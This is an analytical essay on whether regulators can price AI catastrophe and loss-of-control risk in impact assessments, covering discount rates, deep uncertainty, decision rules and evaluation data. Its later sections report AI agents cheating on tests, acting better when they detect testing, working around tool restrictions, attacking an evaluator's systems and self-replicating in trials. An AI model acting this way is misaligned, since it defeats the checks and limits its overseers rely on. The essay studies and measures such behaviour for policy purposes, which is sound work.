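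In slides on the same subject, Jones (2025) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, people who were not very averse to risk would accept a one-time 33% chance that it killed everyone. People with more typical risk aversion would accept 2% or less, because those who are already comfortable gain less from another television than from more years of life. But if AI also cured enough disease to halve death rates, even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because in this model a death from AI is no worse than a death from cancer and only total mortality matters.

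The same method can therefore support a strict rule or a very permissive one. An honest calculation would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the lives AI might save, which the British break-even example leaves out.

### Later losses, foreign lives and future people

As with the American rates, the choice of British discount rate has only a modest effect when the disaster is expected within ten years. Cutting the rate from 3.5% to 1.5% would raise the value of avoiding a loss ten years away by about a fifth.

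In an independent report for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended replacing the 3.5% discount rate with 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for those that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They argue that the benefits of such projects come when people are poorer than usual and an extra pound is worth more. The University of York (2026) reported that the government cut the headline rate to 3% in November 2026, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

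A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe could plausibly qualify for the lower rate. But the reasoning behind that rate applies better to a disaster that makes society poorer than to one that kills everyone, because the second would leave nobody to value the extra pound.

British discount rates also fall as the horizon lengthens. Under HM Treasury's old schedule, avoiding a £1 billion loss a century from now was worth about £51 million. Under Freeman and Groom's schedules, it is worth about £78 million for ordinary projects and £339 million for protective ones. Since 2018 the Treasury has also stopped the calculation at 125 years, so anything later counts for nothing. For irreversible losses such as extinction, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing standard discounting with methods that value keeping options open.

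Whether officials count foreign lives affects the result more than the discount rate does. The British break-even calculation covers 68 million people, less than 1% of the world's population. If officials valued all 8.2 billion people at £2 million each, option 3 would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by only about 1 in 2.3 million. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans, to be cautious, but they point out that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

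Counting only its own residents also leads each country to spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so it is not worth buying alone but would be worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the nuclear commission's standard analysis counts only harm within 50 miles of a plant, which leaves out some of the damage from the accidents that spread furthest.

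Future generations are harder to include because the value of a prevented fatality measures what people would pay to lower their own risk, which does not obviously apply to people who would never be born. Leaving them out matters little to Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, because about 80% of the American life-years that their program would save belong to people already alive. Those life-years alone are worth $517 billion, still more than the program's cost. In Jones's model, adding one future generation the size of the present one triples the value of avoiding extinction. The same tripling would lower the British break-even figure to about 1 in 57,000.

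Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the value of all future generations, since an analyst who kept adding generations could justify almost any cost. A government that counted the absence of all future people as an overwhelming loss might have to pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

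People can also care about extinction for reasons that don't yield a monetary value, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund measures that mostly benefit the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization, up to the amount citizens are willing to pay.

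## When neither the probability nor the size of the loss is known

The value of a prevented fatality helps officials put a price on a disaster, but they also need to know how likely the disaster is. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and experts also disagree about what the catastrophe would look like. This situation is called deep uncertainty. A cost-benefit analysis will still produce an answer, but the answer may depend more on officials' assumptions than on the rule being assessed.

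Suppose Britain required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The rule costs £10 billion, mostly in delayed products, and removes a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of the population. At £2 million a death, the catastrophe would be a loss of £13.6 trillion, so:

benefit = probability of catastrophe × 10% × £13.6 trillion

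The rule pays for itself if the probability is above about 0.74%.

### Choosing an expert

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

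*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Some individuals' estimates are far from both figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

| Source of the probability | Probability | Benefit of the £10 billion rule |
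|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Under £0.14 billion |
| 2026 experts, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | £1.1 billion |
| 2026 experts, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | £27 billion |
| 2023 researchers, median | 5% | £68 billion |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | £136 billion |
| 2023 researchers, mean | 16.2% | £220 billion |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | £1,359 billion |

The table applies every probability to the same loss, although people were not all estimating the same outcome. The 2023 question covered extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures where people lose control of AI but nobody dies. Analysts can't use the value of a prevented fatality to price those futures.

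Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts' survey framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 10% for one and 5% for the rest. Wording therefore seems to matter much less than who is asked. When researchers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began, the average answer was 50.5%.

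Officials could average the experts' estimates instead of choosing one, but the result depends on which average they use. The ordinary mean of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures is about 50%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1%. The rule is worth £680 billion using the ordinary mean and less than £14 billion using the geometric mean.

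Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If the licence also prevented disasters like these, officials could estimate that part of its benefit with more confidence.

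Some economists think officials should not use probabilities for catastrophes. John Kay and Mervyn King write that people can "talk only in terms of stories" about them. Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers, because a government that does nothing has also made a bet. In the example, ministers who reject the licence are acting as if the probability were below 0.74%. Phillips-Robins is right that they can't avoid the bet, but their decision is not evidence that the true probability is below 0.74%.

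### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected-value calculations can also fail because of the worst outcomes. In many areas of life, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict, a pattern statisticians call fat tails. Phillips-Robins cites American share prices, which rose by 50.3% in their best month between 1871 and 2021 and fell by 26.4% in their worst. A bell curve with the same average and spread would have produced a largest rise of about 16% and a largest fall of about 15%.

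The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails can leave the expected loss with no stable value. The argument, known as the dismal theorem, runs as follows:

1. An extra pound is worth more to poorer people. On one common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's income, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.
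2. Nobody knows how widely the possible losses are spread. Analysts have to estimate the spread from past evidence, which contains few extreme disasters or none.
3. That ignorance fattens the tail. Even if losses would follow a bell curve once the spread was known, averaging over all the possible spreads gives extreme losses a much higher probability.
4. Far enough into the tail, the value of an extra pound rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value grows without limit.

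The fourth step depends on how quickly larger falls in income become less likely. Suppose an extra pound becomes 100 times more valuable with each tenfold fall in income. If each fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra pound, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each fall is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

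Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything now to leave a little more for the survivors of a disaster. Weitzman avoids that conclusion by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he bases on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. But the answer then depends on that minimum. An extra pound counts for at most 10,000 times as much as it does today if the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and at most a million times as much if it is 0.1%. Weitzman proves that no finite amount of data removes this dependence.

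The theorem applies only where nobody can put an upper limit on the damage in advance. Loss of control over advanced AI might be such a case, but a biased lending model is not, because it can ruin at most part of the economy.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that falling to zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the world, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat such a disaster as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

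A fat tail alone is also not enough for the theorem to apply. Nordhaus imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and choose 100 metres, then repeat the analysis for increasingly rare earthquakes. Usually the distance stops changing much. The theorem describes the case where it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and beyond, so that no distance is best. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in historical collapses of consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough to produce it.

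He also points out that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If no government could stop the worst asteroid, the chance of it hitting should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defense. Similarly, officials assessing a licence need to know only how much of the risk it would remove.

Nordhaus is more convincing on whether the expected loss can be infinite, at least when losses are counted in deaths, since even human extinction would kill a finite number of people. But Weitzman's more modest claim still holds, because the estimate depends heavily on where officials set the upper limit on losses, including whether they count deaths abroad. Nordhaus could also check his view against past economic collapses, but there is no such record for AI.

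### When a tiny chance outweighs everything else

Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a strangelet, an exotic form of matter that would crush the Earth. The chance was extremely small, but the judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. By that estimate, avoiding even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction is worth $60 million, and a higher estimate could justify banning accelerators.

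Phillips-Robins explains why it is awkward for officials to ignore all such chances. A 99.999% chance of saving a million people is better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. Anyone who accepts every step like this eventually prefers a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the certainty of saving one person. To reject that conclusion, officials have to say which step is wrong.

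Phillips-Robins's practical answer is to trust bigger claims less. A claim that a program will save ten lives is believable, while a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. On some statistical models, the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit rises. This is a good reason to doubt claims about strangelets, but most of the AI forecasts are between 0.08% and 16%, and people buy insurance against risks of that size.

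### Deciding without probabilities

Officials who trust none of the forecasts can use a rule that compares outcomes without weighing how likely they are. The table applies this rule to the licence, which in each row either prevents the whole catastrophe or does nothing. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the better choice would have been. Figures are in billions of pounds.

| What happens | Loss with licence | Loss without | Regret with licence | Regret without |
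|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays under control anyway | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The licence prevents a catastrophe | 10 | 13,600 | 0 | 13,590 |
| The catastrophe happens anyway | 13,610 | 13,600 | 10 | 0 |
| The licence delays AI that would have stopped an equally deadly pandemic | 13,610 | 0 | 13,610 | 0 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. If officials consider only the first two rows, the worst case is a loss of £10 billion with the licence and £13.6 trillion without it, so they should adopt the licence. If they add the third row, the worst case is £10 billion worse with the licence, so they should reject it. The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. As Phillips-Robins notes, no policy rules out the worst case completely, so the rule often gives little guidance.

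Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators. He finds it more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic, officials can't assign it a probability, and preventing it would not cost too much or give up very large gains. The licence arguably meets the first two conditions. It costs only about £150 per resident, but it could fail the third condition if AI would otherwise bring rapid medical progress. A cheap duty to report test results would meet that condition more easily.

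The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* proposes guidance under which agencies would summarise the credible evidence, describe several scenarios and admit when they can't quantify a probability. It also suggests they consider α-maxmin, a softer version of maximin that gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case the rest. In the first two rows, the licence scores higher if α is above 0.07%. Here α has the same role as the probability of the worst case, and officials have no better grounds for choosing α than for choosing that probability.

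Sunstein has also defended a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, under which governments should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they can't estimate its probability reliably, while still considering the cost of those measures and any new risks they create. This principle supports acting on loss of control, but it doesn't determine whether governments should choose a £10 billion licence or a £10 million research program. It can also be a reason to avoid the licence, which itself leads to millions of deaths in the table's last row. Someone therefore still has to judge which danger is more probable.

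Under minimax regret, officials choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. This works better than maximin in the third row, because if a catastrophe happens anyway, the regret from choosing the licence is only its £10 billion cost. Over the first three rows, the largest regret is £10 billion with the licence and £13.59 trillion without it. Including the last row reverses the result by a margin of only £20 billion, however far-fetched the pandemic story is. Adding another policy to the list can also change which of the original two ranks higher.

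In robust decision-making, analysts test each option under many assumptions, rather than relying on a single list of worst cases, and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Suppose they combine three probabilities of catastrophe (0.01%, 1% and 10%) with three guesses at how much of the risk the licence removes (1%, 10% and 50%). The licence is worth its cost in five of the nine combinations. If a duty to test models cost £0.5 billion and removed half as much risk as the licence, it would be worth its cost in six, including those five. But with the highest figures, the licence brings £680 billion of benefits and the duty £340 billion.

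The main weakness is that the analysts choose what to test. The licence is worthwhile in five of the nine combinations, but that does not mean it has a 56% chance of being worthwhile, and anyone could change the tally by adding more pessimistic or optimistic cases. Ministers can still use the method to see which assumptions they would have to believe to conclude that the licence is worthwhile.

A government can also pay to delay its decision until it has better evidence. Suppose it spends £1 billion on an office and legal powers, then waits three years for evidence that is equally likely to show that the probability of catastrophe is 2% or 0.01%. It introduces the licence only if the probability is 2%. The expected net benefit is about £7.6 billion, compared with £3.7 billion for licensing immediately. However, if the delay would lose more than about 29% of the licence's benefit, the government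 should introduce the licence now.

This works only if useful evidence arrives in time. Each side can also claim that its own policy keeps options open. A government can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but researchers who moved abroad because of a licence requirement might never return, even if the government repeals it.

### Stories for underwriters to price

All these methods assume that officials can list what might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen the list, based on an idea from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but the government's description included the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighborhoods affected.

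Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and experienced underwriters estimate how often it might happen and how much it would cost. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have occurred. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new story.

In the model, the expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is its frequency times its average cost. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk and therefore misses:

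(1 − π) × frequency × average cost

If underwriters expect a £100 billion disaster once every 500 years, the expected loss is £200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of that loss reports £50 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate so that a frightening story does not automatically get a high probability. This is sensible because writers have every reason to be vivid. But the separation fails if the underwriters are frightened too, and judging by the model, such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds.

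The proposal is better at finding risks than at measuring them. The model compares the analyst with the underwriters' estimate, not with the truth, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. It also assumes that their mistakes average to zero. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked for the size of the loss but not its probability, which is probably harder to estimate for AI. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes Weitzman's problem.

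Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats disasters as independent, but one successful attack may lead to several more. Writers may keep producing stories that are dramatic or resemble past events. A misaligned AI system might choose an action nobody had written about, so some stories should stay secret. Publishing the stories, however, is part of the plan. Their detailed AI example, in which a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, is about misuse. A story about loss of control would also have to explain why people could not stop the system, and underwriters have no comparable cases for judging that.

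### The precedent of carbon

American officials have already put a price on a deeply uncertain harm with the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, economists predict emissions, then temperatures, then the effects on health and the economy. Phillips-Robins quotes a view that the result is "little more than a guess".

Agencies used the social cost of carbon anyway, partly because a federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the value of reducing carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". Several agencies agreed on a central figure of $21 a ton in 2010. Officials in the first Trump administration used figures as low as about $1, and the EPA chose $190 in 2023. A rule that prevents 100 million tons of emissions is worth about $100 million at the lowest figure and $19 billion at the highest. Much of the difference comes from the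 discount rate and whether officials count harm abroad.

The figure still meant that climate benefits counted toward the total, which unpriced benefits do not. But Phillips-Robins points out that some of the models behind it left out extreme warming, and Weitzman complained that most cost-benefit studies of climate change cut off the worst outcomes. Readers of an impact assessment could easily assume that the figure covered these outcomes too.

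A price for AI risk would be harder to use than a price for carbon. Officials can apply the same price per ton to cars, refrigerators and power stations because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. AI risk has no such unit, so officials would need a new estimate of how much each rule reduces the probability of catastrophe. If they based the price on fraud losses and minor accidents, for which they have records, they would leave out catastrophic losses, as the carbon models do.

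## Can loss-of-control risk be measured well enough to count?

By late 2026 researchers were publishing many numbers about AI systems that break rules or act without permission. These numbers describe several different quantities, but the probability of catastrophe, which an impact assessment requires, is still missing.

Suppose testers ask a model to copy itself to another computer, and it succeeds in six out of ten trials. That success rate measures a capability. How often the model copies itself unasked, say in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, measures what researchers call a propensity. The number of such copies its developer finds in a year, perhaps three, is an incident count. The probability of catastrophe depends on all of these and on whether people could find and delete the copies in time. Researchers can now partly measure capabilities, propensities and incidents. *Frontier AI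 Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers tests of self-replication and strategic deception. But researchers have very little data on whether people could contain a model that had copied itself.

### Capability: how long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarises an AI agent's capability as a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long skilled professionals take, at which the agent should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has the agent try each task six times. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time.

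Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

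The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours.

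A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can act without supervision. The tasks used to measure it also have clear success criteria, which much real work lacks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A longer horizon makes a serious loss of control more feasible, but it does not show that a system would try to cause one.

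### Propensity: how often agents break the rules

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

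Gray Swan classifies this test under loss of control, but most of the behavior it counts is less serious. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file another team was using. That is a bad sign, but the team could presumably stop the agent and rebuild the file.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models had to find hidden strings of text by hacking into simulated systems, within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suggests that training methods matter a lot. Officials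 therefore can't infer how a system tends to behave from its time horizon.

These rates are useful for comparing models on common faults. Rare faults are much harder to measure. If testers see no incident in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that:

incident rate < 3 ÷ n, approximately

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model handling a million tasks a day would cause 3,000 incidents a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without an incident.

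The runs would also have to resemble real use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them and behave better when they are aware of it. More runs would not correct the resulting error. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but doubts whether they are feasible.

### Incidents: what happened outside the laboratory

Until recently, incident data on AI agents barely existed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link shorteners to get past a limit on its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes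 the real-world impact as minimal.

AISI had an incident of its own when it mistakenly gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Dividing these numbers gives a rate of about one in 120 million, which is unreliable because an evaluation can contain many runs and most of the records presumably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. All four evaluations also came from the same outside partner, so they are closer to one mistake than to four independent events.

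Incident counts also depend on how hard companies look for incidents. A company that searches its records will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its models behave better. A regulator that used the raw counts would penalise the more careful company.

Legislators have noticed the incidents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) was given at a September hearing titled "Rogue AI". Officials could estimate the cost of such incidents fairly easily. Suppose companies have 1,000 a year, and each takes £10,000 of staff time to clean up. A rule that halved the number would save £5 million a year. Officials could include that figure in an impact assessment under "loss of control", but it would not account for an incident that nobody could clean up.

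### Public testers after "safety"

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. If the new names meant that governments had lost interest in loss-of-control risk, the institutes' published work should show it.

The British institute kept measuring loss-of-control risk after its change of name. In late 2024, before the change, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Under its new name, it gave up its work on bias but published a benchmark for self-replication in April 2025 and the study of cheating in 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether an unreleased model would attack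 targets it had no permission to attack. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, though the whole environment was simulated.

All of this is closer to loss of control than most of what the institute published before 2025. It also fits the new name, since an AI agent that attacks the wrong computer is a security problem. The institute still measures misuse-related capabilities. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), models tried to break into a simulated company network that had no planted weakness.

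The American change went further. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI, it told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, and CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later that year. A risk without precedent is hard to demonstrate, and the instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" is the clearest official text linking a more innovation-friendly mandate to risks that are easier to prove.

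Yet in late 2025 CAISI did study how agents break rules, by searching its old test records for cheating. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks by satisfying the automatic tests without properly fixing the fault. In three of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer online. CAISI judged that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests but that attempts were much more common. Its main concern was that cheating makes capability scores inaccurate, which could explain why an agency with a narrow mandate produced evidence on propensity.

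An agency's publications are only a rough guide to its priorities because they omit classified work and private advice to developers. Both institutes would also probably have changed their research anyway as AI agents improved.

### What Europe asks companies to estimate

The EU's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and relies largely on their own assessments. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the systemic-risk duties that legislators added to the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

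For each risk, a developer must gather evidence, test the model, build scenarios of how harm could happen, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. It then compares the estimate with limits it set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code therefore asks for the estimate that impact assessments lack. But developers can give it as a number, a word such as "moderate", or a position on a grid. This flexibility is sensible, because developers required to give a percentage would do so even if they had no grounds for it. It also means that the AI Office could receive a complete set of assessments and still have no number to use in a cost-benefit analysis. The office has sought outside contractors to help it test for these risks, including loss of control, but it does not appear to have published its own probability estimate.

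### The argument over perplexity

A dispute between AI companies in late 2026 showed how a convenient number can replace the one people care about. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such limits require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist had already argued for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

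A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, and so on for all N tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Between those two losses, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

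A model's loss is an attractive measure because developers already track it, it changes smoothly, and it has tended to fall as general ability has risen. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and a model's loss is 0.99 per token, or 99 in total. If another company splits the same passage into 130 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 99, but the loss per token is 0.76. Tokenization alone could account for the whole gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open problems. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the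 number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to test their models on the same text.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised a more serious objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

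Kaplan also warned that companies facing such a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The number regulators watched would then stay the same while models became more capable and perhaps less predictable. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and tied them to progress in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity is several steps removed from loss-of-control risk, and nobody in the dispute claimed that it measures that risk. Perplexity partly predicts capability. A model needs capability to take a dangerous action, and whether that action leads to disaster depends on the model's behavior and on how people respond.

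### From test results to a probability

Risk modellers try to connect those steps. They describe a way that a catastrophe might happen, break it into stages, and estimate the probability of each stage given the one before. For loss of control, a simple version has four stages, with invented ranges for a single year:

| Stage | Low | High | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some system has the necessary abilities | 50% | 100% | Capability tests |
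| It tries to escape human direction | 0.1% | 10% | Propensity tests, with doubts about realism |
| People fail to stop it | 1% | 50% | A few minor incidents |
| The failure grows into a catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% | None |
| **All four** | **1 in 200 million** | **1 in 200** | |

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of a million. Perfect capability tests would reduce that factor to 500,000, and also measuring propensity exactly would reduce it to 5,000. Most published measurements concern the stages at the top of the table, but much of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from those at the bottom. The stages may also be linked, since a system better at causing harm is probably harder to stop.

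Where data are missing, modellers use expert elicitation, in which specialists give a probability and a range, see one another's reasoning, and then answer again. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI ran a pilot in which experts used an AI model's results on a set of hacking challenges to estimate probabilities for an attack. Experts on cyberattacks can compare their estimates with thousands of past cases. Estimates for the last two stages of a loss of control would mostly be structured opinion, though collecting them would at least show which stage the experts disagreed about.

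Evaluators with much better access than most regulators have also not quantified the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were "low", but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In 2023, British officials also used "low" to describe the reduction in harm they expected from advisory principles.

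Outsiders can't easily check such a judgment. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own document. METR also aims to produce the first comprehensive assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry (*Progress Report*, 2025).

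No regulator appears to have used a probabilistic model of AI loss of control in an impact assessment, although nuclear regulators use probabilistic models of meltdowns.

An impact assessment depends on the difference a rule makes, and regulators could make more use of testers to measure part of that difference directly. AISI ran its simulated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Testers could run the same scenarios with the safeguards on. If the share with an unauthorised attack fell from 8% to 1%, officials considering whether to make those safeguards compulsory could replace one of the guesses in the table with a measured effect. They could not assume that the risk of catastrophe would also fall by seven-eighths, because the rare failures that matter most might have a different cause.

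## Is the framing the cause, or the method of counting?

Better tests may eventually supply some of the numbers officials lack. Whether officials use them depends on why loss-of-control risk is missing from their totals. The tradeoff framing is one possible reason. Other possible reasons are accounting methods that favor known costs, legal mandates that cover only certain harms, how little people knew when they wrote the documents, and lobbying.

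### What each explanation predicts

Each of these causes should leave a different pattern in official documents:

- If the framing is to blame, governments that present safety and innovation as opposed aims should value less of the harm than governments that use the same method but talk differently.
- If accounting methods are to blame, officials should leave out near-term harms too, whatever their ministers say about innovation.
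- If legal mandates are to blame, the risk should be missing where the law covers only products, consumers or rights, and appear once the law covers more.
- If ignorance is to blame, later documents should deal with the risk better than earlier ones.
- If lobbying is to blame, the gaps should match what companies asked for.

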